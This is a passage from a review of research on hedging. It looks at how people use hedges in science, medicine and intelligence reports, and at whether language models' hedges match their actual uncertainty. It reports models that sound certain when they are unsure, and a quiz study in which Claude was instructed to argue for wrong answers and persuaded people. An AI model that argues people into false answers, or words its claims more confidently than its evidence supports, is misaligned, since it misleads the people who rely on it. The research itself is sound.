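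This ambiguity limits what hedge counts can show about writers' motives. Martín-Martín (2008), in *The Mitigation of Scientific Claims in Research Papers*, compared 20 English and 20 Spanish articles in clinical and health psychology. Words such as "may", "suggest" and "generally" were much more frequent in the English articles, and Martín-Martín concludes that these articles protect the author's face more. But the counts would be the same if psychologists writing in English were more careful to state the limits of their findings.

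Hedges may also reduce a statement's credibility slightly, although Martín-Martín, drawing on Salager-Meyer, suggests that they can increase it. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports a test in which participants rated conclusions written as plain general statements in the present tense, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants judged the hedged conclusions to apply less widely than the plain ones, as they should if the hedges are meant for precision, but also to be slightly less credible. They judged the past-tense conclusions to apply less widely than the plain ones too, but to be slightly more credible. Writers who want to limit a claim may therefore lose less trust by reporting the result in the past tense than by adding "might".

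### Doubt or tact

Psychologists have tried to separate doubt from tact by asking people directly. In *Tactful or Doubtful?*, Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) proposed that people judge "possibly" to mean a higher probability when it refers to a more serious illness because they assume that a doctor giving bad news is being gentle. On this account, "possibly" expresses moderate doubt in "it is possibly going to snow tomorrow", but in "your bad breath is possibly the reason people shun you" it only makes the remark gentler, and the speaker means that bad breath is very likely the reason.

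In one study, 810 adults in France imagined a family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and also that they would "possibly" become deaf. The two conditions were about equally common in France, with an incidence of about 4%, so frequency could not explain a difference in the answers. For each condition, participants rated how well each of ten probabilities, from 10% to 100%, matched what the doctor thought. They then said whether the doctor had used the word because he was unsure or to break the news tactfully. For insomnia, 17.4% of participants thought he was being tactful, compared with 60% for deafness.

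The table gives the average of the probabilities that participants rated highest.

| | Participants who heard doubt | Participants who heard tact | All participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | 0.57 (669 people) | 0.71 (141 people) | 0.59 |
| Deafness | 0.55 (324 people) | 0.74 (486 people) | 0.67 |

The 295 people who heard doubt in both sentences took "possibly" to mean about the same for both conditions, with averages of 0.57 for insomnia and 0.56 for deafness. The overall gap between 0.59 for insomnia and 0.67 for deafness therefore comes from the larger share of people who heard tact in the deafness sentence. If only 17.4% had heard tact in that sentence, as in the insomnia sentence, the average for deafness would have been about 0.58.

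However, participants sorted themselves into these groups after giving their ratings. Someone who had already rated deafness as probable, for whatever reason, might then have chosen "tactfully" because it fitted that rating. The researchers also left out 131 people who considered insomnia worse news than deafness. Still, only 29 of the 810 showed the opposite pattern, interpreting the hedge as tact for insomnia and as doubt for deafness.

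A doctor who is unsure can alarm a patient by saying "possibly", because the patient takes the word as tact and assumes that the real probability is higher. The assumption is reasonable because people often use probability words tactfully. Bonnefon and Villejoubert cite Youmans (2001), who judged that American English speakers used 39% of their probability terms to manage face rather than to convey likelihood.

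Sirota and Juanchich (2015) tested speakers instead of listeners in *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*. They asked 132 Americans to imagine that a friend had bought a used car without a warranty, and that they themselves thought it had a 50% chance of breaking down in the next few months. In a second scenario, a friend's shares had a 50% chance of losing their value. Participants chose one of seven phrases to tell the friend, ranging from "a very small probability" to "quite probable", with "evenly probable" in the middle. They then picked the option that best described their intention.

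Speakers made 136 of the 264 choices to convey the probability they had in mind, 69 to be tactful, 41 to be cautious in case they were wrong, and 18 for some other reason. Tact and caution together account for 41.6% of the choices. The table combines both scenarios.

| Speaker's intention | Choices | Phrase below 50% | "Evenly probable" | Phrase above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To inform | 136 | 10% | 56% | 35% |
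| To be tactful | 69 | 39% | 29% | 32% |
| To be cautious | 41 | 44% | 20% | 37% |

Speakers who wanted to inform the friend chose the accurate phrase about twice as often as tactful speakers did, and they rarely played the risk down. Sirota and Juanchich also asked participants what number each phrase meant to them. By those numbers, the informative speakers conveyed an average risk of about 57%. Compared with that average, the risk conveyed was about 7 percentage points lower for tactful speakers and about 12 points lower for cautious speakers.

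The tactful speakers' average was therefore about 50%, closer to the true risk than the average of the speakers who were trying to inform. But a friend hears only one phrase, and most of the tactful speakers chose one that implied too low or too high a risk. In this experiment, politeness made the words less informative mainly by making the choice of phrase more erratic.

The setting was artificial, so participants risked no real friendship. They could name only one intention even if they had two, and because they named it after choosing the phrase, some may have invented a reason for a careless choice. Sirota and Juanchich note that listeners in earlier experiments with similar scenarios thought speakers mainly wanted to protect themselves, whereas the speakers here mostly said they wanted to inform. But the speakers in those earlier scenarios were experts, and people may expect experts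 to worry more about their reputations.

### Radiologists' phrases and later scans

A speaker's intentions matter less if someone can check the hedges against the facts. This is possible in radiology, where doctors describe chest X-rays with phrases such as "possibly" and "likely", and some patients later have a CT scan, which shows far more detail. In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) collected 2,662 pairs of X-ray and CT reports from a Boston hospital and treated the CT report as the truth. They used a survey of how radiologists understood each phrase to decide how much confidence it conveys. They represented each phrase as a range of probabilities, since people rarely take "likely" to mean one exact number.

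Radiologists' wording exaggerated the difference between doubtful and probable cases. The condition was present more often than weak phrases such as "possibly" implied, and less often than strong ones such as "likely" implied. Radiologists were generally too cautious about atelectasis, a common partial collapse of the lung, and too confident about infection, which is harder to recognise on an X-ray.

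If radiologists hedged mainly to protect themselves, conditions would turn up more often than each of their hedging phrases implied. This is true of "possibly" but not of "likely". Wang and colleagues point out that the pattern also matches earlier research on how people perceive probabilities in general, so a social motive isn't needed to explain it.

The choice of hedge also depends partly on habit. One radiologist often wrote "may" and another often wrote "likely", and their accuracy differed too. Wang and colleagues calculated which substitutions would bring the wording closer to the facts. For edema, or fluid in the lungs, they recommend replacing some uses of "present" and "likely" with "may". Their advice improved accuracy on reports set aside for testing, but they have not tried it on working radiologists.

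The CT reports are an imperfect standard because they also contain hedges. A language model extracted the findings from both kinds of report and was less accurate on the CT reports. Doctors often order a CT scan when an X-ray leaves them in doubt, so patients who have both may be unusual, and the results may not apply to routine X-rays.

### Hedged papers and failed replications

Hedges in research papers can be checked against replications, in which other researchers repeat the study. If authors hedge where their evidence is weak, hedged findings should fail to replicate more often than findings stated firmly. No sound published study appears to have tested this by counting the hedges attached to particular findings and comparing them with replication results.

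The closest evidence concerns wording in general. Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues (2024), in *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science*, examined 299 preregistered replications in the social sciences. They found that the original paper's language helped predict whether a study would replicate, even after they accounted for the study's design, results and authors. Papers on studies that replicated tended to be confident and detailed, while papers on studies that failed to replicate were vaguer and showed more signs of persuasion.

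We would expect this result if authors' wording partly reflects how sure they are. But vagueness and hedging are different. "The drug may cut recovery time by two days" is hedged but quite specific, while "the drug has important effects on recovery" is vague without a hedge. Persuasive language may also include boosters rather than hedges. The result therefore doesn't show that a paper with more hedges is less likely to replicate.

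Predictions based on a paper's text can also reflect its field rather than the strength of its finding. *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* re-examines a program by Youyou and colleagues that uses the text of psychology papers to estimate how likely each is to replicate. The estimates were related to statistical results and sample sizes that were not given to the program, which suggests that it had learned something about the quality of the evidence. But 75 of 220 common features of language were also related to the estimates, and five remained so after a correction for the number of comparisons. For example, papers that mentioned more names of people, places and other entities received lower estimates. Since style differs between journals and branches of psychology, the estimates may partly reflect a paper's journal or branch. A study of hedges would face the same problem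 unless it compared papers within one branch.

Replication is also a less certain standard than it sounds. Devezer and Buzbas (2026) point out in *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not replicable" is not Itself Scientifically Replicable* that exact replications are rarely attainable, so the original and the repeat usually differ in ways that matter. Suppose one team reports without a hedge that a lesson improves ten-year-olds' reading, and another finds no improvement among eight-year-olds. The second result counts as a failed replication, even though the first team may have had good reason to be confident.

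### Vocabularies fixed by rule

Some organisations set rules for which hedge an author uses. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, assigns a range of probabilities to each phrase on its likelihood scale. American intelligence agencies do the same under a 2015 directive, ICD 203.

| IPCC phrase | IPCC range | Intelligence phrase | Intelligence range |
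|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

The same word means different things in the two systems. An event with a probability of 60% is "likely" in an intelligence report but "about as likely as not" in an IPCC report, and an event with a probability of 85% is "very likely" in the first and "likely" in the second. Both scales are conventions, but a reader who knows which one applies can recover the approximate probability.

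Both systems also separate likelihood from confidence in the assessment. The IPCC rates its confidence from very low to very high, based on the quality and amount of the evidence and how well it agrees. Under the intelligence directive, analysts must not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers may confuse them. An analyst may judge a coup unlikely with high confidence because good sources inside the army report no unrest. If there are no sources, the analyst may still judge a coup unlikely because coups in that country are rare, but with low confidence.

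Reviewers of medical research use a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of evidence, and the rating determines how they word their conclusions. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty and is rated lower if, for example, the trials have flaws, contradict one another or include too few patients. Under the GRADE working group's guidance, a reviewer writes that a treatment "reduces" pain when certainty is high, "probably reduces" it when certainty is moderate and "may reduce" it when certainty is low. If certainty is very low, the reviewer writes that the evidence is very uncertain. "Probably" here describes how certain the evidence is, not a percentage, so nobody can check it by asking whether 70% or 80% of such treatments work.

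Intelligence forecasts are easier to check than climate projections for the end of the century, because they often concern events within a few months or years. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what happened. The stated probabilities matched the outcomes well. Where they missed, analysts had mostly been too cautious, especially on the forecasts that mattered most for policy. That extra caution could be self-protection, since mistakes on important questions are the most embarrassing, or analysts may think harder about what might go wrong when the stakes are high.

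Readers may not interpret a hedge the way its writers define it. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked volunteers what probabilities sentences from an IPCC report were meant to convey. Their estimates tended to be closer to 50% than the official ranges, so they took "very likely" to mean something less probable than intended, and "very unlikely" something more probable. This happened even when they had the official table to consult. Their estimates were closer to the intended meaning when the numbers appeared next to the phrase, and Budescu and colleagues later found a similar benefit across 24 countries.

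Writers and readers need to share a convention for what hedges mean. Suppose one radiologist writes "may" when a condition is present in 30% of cases and "likely" when it is present in 70%, while a second writes "may" at 70% and "likely" at 90%. Each uses the words consistently, and a doctor who knows both radiologists can interpret their reports. But in an unsigned report, "may" could mean either 30% or 70%. If both radiologists used the same scale, the doctor would learn more from the word, although each radiologist would have less freedom in choosing it.

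A hedge can therefore be both conventional and informative. If authors put "may" in every discussion section because discussions usually contain it, readers learn nothing about the claim from the word. GRADE's rule is also a convention, but it ties the word to the state of the evidence. A reviewer who is convinced that a treatment works must still write "may reduce" if the trials are small and contradictory. Readers then learn from the hedge that the evidence is weak, even though it doesn't express the reviewer's own doubt.

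Unwritten conventions can work in a similar way. Dudley-Evans quotes the linguist Larry Selinker (1979), who noted that scientists state observed facts firmly but add "may be" to interpretations, because someone can always propose another explanation. A student could learn this habit by imitation, without weighing the evidence for any claim. Readers could still use the student's hedges to tell interpretations from observations, but not to tell a well-supported interpretation from a guess.

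## How often language models hedge, compared with people

Language models do not consistently hedge more or less than people. In a quiz game where the aim was to persuade people, a model hedged less than human players did. In essays written to a prompt that asked for honesty about uncertainty, four models marked the certainty of their claims roughly as often as human experts did, but more of the models' markers were vague.

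Counting hedges can reveal differences in style, but it can't show whether a particular hedge was warranted, in a model's writing or a person's. If a model writes "may" twice as often as a historian, the model may hedge too much, the historian may hedge too little, or the model may have answered harder questions.

### Persuaders in a quiz game

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paired 354 quiz takers with human persuaders and another 354 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. Each quiz had ten questions with two possible answers. The persuader argued by chat for the correct answer on some questions and the wrong one on others, and human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% of the time with humans.

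Claude used fewer hedges per word than people did. Liu and colleagues counted words and phrases from one of Hyland's lists, such as "maybe", "probably" and "in my opinion", and the difference was six times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But Claude wrote about 70 words per question and people wrote about 14. If each used one hedge per question, people would hedge once every 14 words and Claude once every 70. A person might type "maybe B, I saw it on TV", while Claude might hedge its answer once and then add three sentences of reasons. The lower rate therefore doesn't show that Claude hedged a smaller share of its answers.

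Claude also had instructions to persuade, which gave it good reason to sound sure. The overall rate combines chats in which the persuader argued for the right answer with chats in which it argued for the wrong one. Comparing the two groups would reveal more about uncertainty, since a persuader whose hedges depended on whether its claims were true should hedge more when defending an answer it knows to be false.

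Claude's lower rate of hedging does not seem to explain why it was more persuasive, because the rate of hedging did not predict whether quiz takers went along with the persuader. The use of "maximizers", words such as "completely" and "totally" that express the top of a scale, did predict this, and Claude used more of them than people did. Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude's extremely confident claims may have helped, but they counted words without checking how each was used.

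### "Performed hesitancy" in essays

A model can also sound cautious without using "may" or "probably". It can write that a question is "deeply nuanced" or that much depends on one's perspective. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) counts such phrases separately and calls them "performed hesitancy".

Bakhshi divides expressions of commitment into genuine markers, which are tied to evidence, and performed hesitancy. Genuine markers include boosters as well as hedges. Among them are verbs such as "may" and "must", adverbs such as "probably" and "clearly", phrases that give a basis for the claim ("judging by the biopsy results") and words that indicate the kind of evidence ("we measured", "the record suggests"). Performed hesitancy consists of stock phrases about complexity, such as "admits no easy answers", which describe a matter as difficult without explaining why, and references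 to an unnamed condition or viewpoint, as in "from a certain perspective, free will and determinism are compatible".

The study covers 225 argumentative texts in English. Experts wrote 75 of them for outlets such as *Aeon* and *The New Yorker*, and non-experts wrote another 75 for *Real Life Magazine* and the publishing site Medium. All 150 predate ChatGPT. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the other 75 in answer to questions based on the topics of the expert texts. A language model labelled every sentence. The first two columns below convert Bakhshi's averages to markers per 100 sentences, and the other two are calculated from those two.

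| Writers | Tied to evidence | Performed | Both together | Performed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28.3 | 5.7 | 34.0 | 17% |
| Human non-experts | 18.2 | 5.8 | 24.0 | 24% |
| Language models | 24.2 | 11.4 | 35.6 | 32% |

Models used performed markers at twice the human rate, but they used about as many markers in total as the experts did, so models and experts differ mainly in the kind of marker they use. The two human groups used performed markers at almost the same rate, which suggests that these markers aren't simply a sign of inexpert writing. This similarity also makes editing an unlikely explanation for the lower human rate, because many posts on Medium have no editor, while magazine editors may well cut phrases like "deeply nuanced".

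Vague gestures seem to account for most of the gap. Bakhshi reports 7.3 complexity phrases per model essay and 4.6 per expert essay. Subtracting these from the totals leaves roughly four or five vague gestures per model essay and fewer than one per expert essay.

One of Bakhshi's summary measures hides this pattern. It is meant to compare the two kinds of marker, and its formula is

ratio = g / (p + 1)

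where g is the number of evidence-tied markers per sentence and p the number of performed ones. Bakhshi interprets a value above 1 as meaning that evidence-tied markers outweigh performed ones. But p is so small here that the denominator is always close to 1, and the ratio is little more than g itself. Experts score 0.27, although they used five evidence-tied markers for every performed one. On this measure the models, at 0.22, come out ahead of the non-experts, at 0.17. Dividing g by p directly reverses their order, with about 2.1 for the models and 3.1 for the non-experts.

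#### The effect of the prompt

The prompt is a serious problem for the comparison because it included instructions to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty". As far as anyone knows, the human authors had no such instructions. Bakhshi thinks the last instruction probably led the models to use more evidence-tied markers and less performed hesitancy, so that the true gap between models and people is larger than the measured one.

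The opposite is at least as plausible. A model told to write 1,500 words on free will and show that it takes uncertainty seriously has no evidence like biopsy results to cite, so a simple way to comply is to write that the question has no easy answers. The request for a counterargument may also prompt phrases such as "from a certain perspective". Bakhshi did not run the models without these instructions, so the data fit either account.

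The way the essays ended raises the same doubt. The models left the question open in 18 of their 75 essays, compared with 6 of the non-experts' and 2 of the experts'. Bakhshi suggests that models have learned phrases such as "remains an open question" as a surface pattern and add them even where the evidence doesn't call for them. But a writer told to be honest about uncertainty might also end an essay this way. Giving people and models the same questions, half with the instruction and half without, would show how much of the difference depends on the prompt.

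#### What the two categories measure

Bakhshi classifies hedges as "performed" by their wording alone, although the term suggests that the writer feels no doubt. Bakhshi's own examples show how hard the category is to apply. "It depends on how one defines causation" counts as performed on the grounds that it leaves the condition unspecified, but it does name a condition, and for some philosophical questions the statement is simply correct. A "may" that a writer adds out of habit counts as tied to evidence, even if the writer has none in mind. Bakhshi also did not formally check the language model's labels against those of human readers.

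The distinction is still useful because only one of the two kinds of hedge includes a reason for caution. "Judging by the biopsy results, the tumour may respond" gives a reason that another doctor could examine, while "The relationship is deeply nuanced" gives none. A model that uses the second kind more often will sound careful without helping readers decide which of its claims to check.

Bakhshi found no significant differences between the four models on the summary measures, and concluded that the pattern is common to language models in general. But the study included only 12 essays from Gemini and 13 from Claude, so it could easily have missed moderate differences. All four models also received the same instructions, which could have made their essays more alike.

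### Doctors' corrections to AI drafts

Medical notes allow a closer comparison, because the model and the doctor describe the same patient. Some clinics use software that drafts the note from the audio of a consultation, and the doctor then corrects and signs it. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with final versions for 62,811 sections of notes from the University of California's health system.

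Zhou and colleagues concentrated on passages that doctors had rewritten. These contained 6,990 hedges before editing and 10,381 afterwards, an increase of almost half. Doctors added hedges to 4,803 sections that had none, and removed every hedge from 3,135 others. The researchers conclude that doctors add hedges more often than they remove them.

However, the rewritten passages also became longer, from an average of 3.8 words per section to 5.45. Dividing the hedges by the words gives about 29 per 1,000 before editing and 30 after. The sentences that doctors added from scratch contain about 31 per 1,000. By this measure, hedges are about as common in doctors' writing as in the draft text they replaced. Doctors may have replaced that text for reasons unrelated to hedging, though, so it may not be typical of the drafts as a whole.

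The word list adds to the difficulty because its 536 entries include "or" and "if", which often express no doubt about a diagnosis ("return if the fever persists"). Swaps between these two words are among the most common changes in the data. Three reviewers had labelled 386 of the entries as making a statement less certain and only 46 as making it more certain. Zhou and colleagues used these labels to score the direction of each edit, and found that 3,440 sections shifted towards uncertainty and 2,516 towards certainty. But because most of the listed words count as uncertain, almost any edit that lengthens a passage will tend to push its score towards uncertainty.

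Direct substitutions avoid this problem because they don't depend on length. Doctors changed "likely" to "possibly" 71 times, the most frequent substitution, and to "possible" another 20 times. The reverse changes are not among the ten most common, so each occurred at most 19 times. Doctors therefore seem to have preferred the weaker claim when they changed the strength of a hedge, although 91 substitutions are very few for more than 60,000 sections.

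These edits could reflect either evidence or custom. A doctor who has examined the patient may know that "likely" is too strong. But in earlier interviews that Zhou and colleagues cite, doctors said they "tend to hedge more in medicine" and described phrases such as "low suspicion" as legal protection. Telling these motives apart would require comparing the edited diagnoses with later test results, as researchers did for the radiologists' phrases.

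Hedges also need to be distinguished from disclaimers, which are common in medical advice from chatbots. "I am not a doctor" describes the speaker, and "please see a professional" is advice to the reader. Neither makes the claim less firm. For example, "this rash is probably eczema" hedges the diagnosis, but "this rash is eczema, but I am not a doctor" does not. A company could remove every disclaimer from its chatbot's answers without changing how often it hedges.

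### Scientific papers since ChatGPT

Many researchers now use language models to write or edit their papers. If models hedge much more or less than scientists do, the rate of hedging in new papers should change. Such a change would be only indirect evidence, because nobody knows which sentences a model wrote.

Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, examined 638,937 abstracts of preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Three of their four collections come from arXiv and cover artificial intelligence, quantitative biology and statistics. The fourth comes from medRxiv and covers medical research. For each collection, they fitted one straight line to the monthly rate of hedging before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and another to the rate afterwards, then compared the slopes. They did the same for words that express certainty.

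| Abstracts | Change in slope, hedges | Change in slope, certainty words |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | −1.31 | +1.10 (not significant) |
| Quantitative biology | −0.56 | +0.65 (not significant) |
| Statistics | −0.98 | +0.70 |
| Medicine | +0.81 | +1.39 |

The unit is the feature's normal variation before ChatGPT (one standard deviation), per year. The figures show that, relative to its earlier course, the trend in hedging turned downwards in the three arXiv collections and upwards in medRxiv. Hubarava and Ineichen write that hedging "declined" in the arXiv collections and "increased" in medRxiv, but the figures do not show this, as they caution elsewhere in the paper. A change in slope is different from a change in level. If hedges had been rising by three per 10,000 words each year and then rose by only one, the slope would have changed by −2, even though authors were still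 hedging more every year.

Medical abstracts came to use more certainty words as well as more hedges, so authors there did not simply become more cautious. The medRxiv data begin in June 2019, so the earlier trend is based on little more than three years, most of them during the COVID-19 pandemic. A change in the kinds of studies people posted could have altered the trend even without chatbots. Hubarava and Ineichen do not claim that language models caused any of these changes.

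*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) has a much longer baseline and uses full papers. It covers all 14,262 papers in the 44 proceedings of CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction, from 1982 to 2026. The typical paper had 98 hedges per 10,000 words in 1982 and 100 in 2026. The rate showed no lasting trend in between, unlike in the four fields where Yang and Guo found a decline of over a third.

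Hedging barely changed when chatbots arrived. Kosch and colleagues compared the proceedings of 2021 to 2023 with those of 2024 to 2026, the first that authors could have written with widely available models. Hedges rose from 95.9 to 97.8 per 10,000 words, a difference that chance could explain. About three quarters of the earlier shifts between neighbouring three-year periods were larger. Boosters rose from 42.5 to 49.4, their largest shift on record. The list of boosters includes "show" and "demonstrate", so part of that rise may come from a fashion for those verbs rather than from greater confidence.

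The frequency of some other words in the same papers changed sharply. "Delve", which many people associate with ChatGPT, became about nine times as common between 2022 and 2024 before falling back, while "underscore" was still rising in 2026. Chatbots therefore probably influenced the wording of CHI papers, either directly or by making certain words fashionable, without changing how often authors hedged. This would happen if the models had learned the usual style of such papers and so hedged about as often as the authors they helped, but also if they polished sentences and left the authors' hedges in place.

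A real difference between models and scientists could be hard to detect in such data. Kosch and colleagues cite an estimate by Liang and colleagues that up to 22% of computer science papers showed signs of modification by a language model in late 2024. If models had written all of those papers from scratch and hedged 30% less than human authors, the overall rate would fall by only about 7%, which is within the range of variation in hedging at CHI since 1982. In practice, authors revise what a model gives them, so the fall would be even smaller.

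### Comparing model text across disciplines

The most direct counting test of the register reading would compare how often models hedge in different disciplines. A model that has learned the conventions of each field should hedge about twice as often in a philosophy article as in a physics article, as human authors do. None of the five studies above makes this comparison. Bakhshi's essays range from philosophy to technology policy, but the counts combine all the topics.

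The nearest evidence is a breakdown by medical specialty in Zhou and colleagues' data. On average, dermatologists, rheumatologists and neurologists made the drafts less certain, while endocrinologists and urologists made them more certain. If the software had already matched each specialty's usual wording, the edits should not have gone in opposite directions. This suggests the drafts followed a more general style, which doctors then adapted to their own field. But the specialties may also have used the two competing products in different proportions, and a skin lesion awaiting a biopsy may leave more room for doubt than a blood test for a hormone.

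A proper comparison would give several models the same task in each of Hyland's eight disciplines, without mentioning uncertainty in the prompt, and use a single word list to count hedges in the outputs and in human articles. This test would be better at ruling out the register reading than at confirming it. If models hedged at the same rate in every discipline, they could not be following each field's habits and would more likely have a house style. If they reproduced the gap between disciplines found in human articles, the cause could still be either convention or the state of the evidence, as it is for human writers.

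## Whether unprompted hedges predict a model's errors and doubts

To find out whether a model's hedges carry information, researchers have to compare individual answers and check whether the hedged ones are wrong more often, or whether the model was less sure of them. Unprompted hedges, which a model writes without being asked how sure it is, are somewhat more common in wrong answers than in right ones, but most wrong answers contain none. In several tests, models wrote almost no unprompted hedges, even when their answers changed from one attempt to the next. Models hedge more when a prompt asks them to, but often in answers that don't warrant it.

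### Hedges on wrong answers

The most direct evidence on whether unprompted hedges predict errors comes from the experiment by Sadi and colleagues with complete and incomplete questions. The instructions were to give accurate and concise answers, with no mention of uncertainty. Hedges were more than twice as common in wrong answers as in correct ones, and 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged answers.

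Hedges predicted errors barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56. If a reader had time to check only 200 of the roughly 1,170 answers, checking the hedged ones would turn up about 128 errors, compared with about 89 from checking 200 at random. About 390 errors would still remain, because three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge.

Gemma 4 31B, from Google, hedged 39% of its wrong answers, while Nemotron 3 Super, from Nvidia, hedged about 18%. Gemma may be better at recognising doubtful answers, or it may hedge more in general. Its hedging rate on correct answers would show which, but Sadi and colleagues give that rate only for all five models together.

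Missing information in a question did not reliably make hedges more common in wrong answers, even though a model that has to guess what a question refers to has an obvious reason to hedge. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption about what was meant, such as "assuming you mean Geronimo", or mentioned that something was missing.

The apparent link between hedges and errors depends partly on how Sadi and colleagues classified the answers. They did not count "likely" as a hedge. If the models used it mostly in wrong answers, hedges predict errors better than 0.56 suggests. A later check showed that the two raters had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, including one that began "I'm not sure which team you're referring to". Sadi and colleagues reclassified 247 such replies as non-answers. If they had kept counting these replies as errors, hedging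 would probably have looked like a much better predictor of error, because so many of the supposed errors would have contained "I'm not sure".

The choice of questions matters too. Over half of the specialist questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common false beliefs. A model that has absorbed such a belief may repeat it without any internal doubt, so a missing hedge there is little evidence of whether the model hedges when it is unsure. Sadi and colleagues report error rates for specialist and general questions separately, but not hedging rates, so readers can't directly check whether hedges predict errors within each group, as the earlier example of two fields showed they would need to. The study's statistical model partly makes up for this by allowing for a different hedging rate on each question.

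All five models are openly downloadable, and the evidence on closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude is less precise. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) reports a test in which the British fact-checking charity put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news story about the test, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. It also reports a remark by the charity's chief executive, Chris Morris, that answers came in the same confident tone whether they were right or out of date. His remark is an impression rather than a count of hedges. The charity does score whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty, but as part of a broader "transparency" criterion that also covers citing sources.

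The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, used more than 22,000 prompts about public services to test models including Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* (2026), the chatbots rarely said they didn't know an answer. This finding doesn't show how often they hedged, because a chatbot can hedge an answer without saying it doesn't know.

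### How to score faithfulness

A model may give the same wrong answer every time, so a wrong answer without a hedge isn't necessarily a failure to express doubt. To distinguish confident errors from unexpressed doubt, researchers need an estimate of the model's internal confidence. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) proposed a method for estimating it that later studies have adapted.

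One method first splits a response into separate claims. For example, a response might state flatly that Barack Obama is an American politician and then add "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure". A second language model rates how decisive each claim sounds, from 0 to 1. The rating represents how likely a reader would think the claim is to be true after seeing only the response.

The researchers then put the same question to the original model 20 more times, and the judge checks how many of the new answers contradict the claim. The model's confidence is the share that do not. "Honolulu" and "Hawaii" don't contradict each other, so a model that alternates between them still counts as sure of where Obama was born. The score for the whole response is:

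faithfulness = 1 − the average of |decisiveness − confidence| over its claims

Suppose a model states without hedging that a film came out in 1994, so the decisiveness is 1.0. Eight of the 20 new answers give a different year, so the confidence is 0.6. The gap is 0.4, so the faithfulness is 0.6. If the model had used a phrase that readers take to mean about 60%, the faithfulness would have been 1. A phrase with a decisiveness of 0.2 would also have scored 0.6, because hedging too much lowers the score as much as hedging too little.

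A plain average of these scores would depend heavily on the test. A model that always sounds certain gets a faithfulness score equal to its confidence, so it would average 0.95 on questions where its confidence averages 0.95. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten groups by confidence, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1. They average the faithfulness scores within each group, then average the ten results, and call this cMFG (conditional mean faithful generation). The model that always sounds certain scores about 0.05 in the lowest group, 0.15 in the next and so on up to 0.95, so its cMFG is 0.5 however easy the test is.

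Yona and colleagues use 0.5 as the baseline score for wording that ignores confidence. But a model that hedges every answer to the same degree scores above 0.5 under the formula, even though its hedges are just as uninformative. The table is based on the assumption that confidence is spread evenly within each group.

| Decisiveness of every answer | cMFG |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (always certain) | 0.50 |
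| 0.9 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 (always "maybe") | 0.75 |

A model that wrote "maybe" in every answer could score 0.75 on cMFG without helping readers find the answers it is unsure of. When a prompt raises a model's cMFG from 0.5 to 0.7, the model may be hedging the answers it is unsure of, or it may just be hedging more often.

### Unprompted and requested hedges

Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini and two GPT models on two sets of short factual questions. When the prompt asked only for an answer of at most one sentence, none of the models hedged, and their cMFG was between 0.52 and 0.57. Yet they often had reason for doubt, since even the most confident model had an average confidence of only about 0.8 on the harder set. The models Sadi and colleagues tested hedged about 17% of their answers. These models are two years newer, but the prompts and the method of counting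 also differ, so the higher rate isn't good evidence that models now hedge more.

In another condition, Yona and colleagues asked the models to hedge whenever they were uncertain, sometimes giving examples. The models then hedged, but their decisiveness was still only weakly linked to their confidence. They hedged some answers that they gave consistently and didn't hedge some that they kept changing. Only two results were above 0.6, Gemini Ultra's 0.70 on the harder questions and GPT-4's 0.63.

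With the plain prompt, a model stated that Harold Pinter wrote the screenplay for *The Dress*. When asked to hedge, it answered "probably Alex van Warmerdam". The model evidently had no firm answer, but the wording of its first reply gave no sign of doubt.

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, repeated the comparison with 16 models and ten datasets, ranging from trivia to mathematics. When not asked to hedge, the models often didn't, and they sounded almost completely certain even when they were very unsure. Their average cMFG was between 0.36 and 0.54. The lowest individual scores need caution because confidence groups with no answers probably pulled them down. If all ten groups contained answers, even a model whose wording was as misleading as possible on every answer would score 0.25, yet several scores are below that, including two of 0.00.

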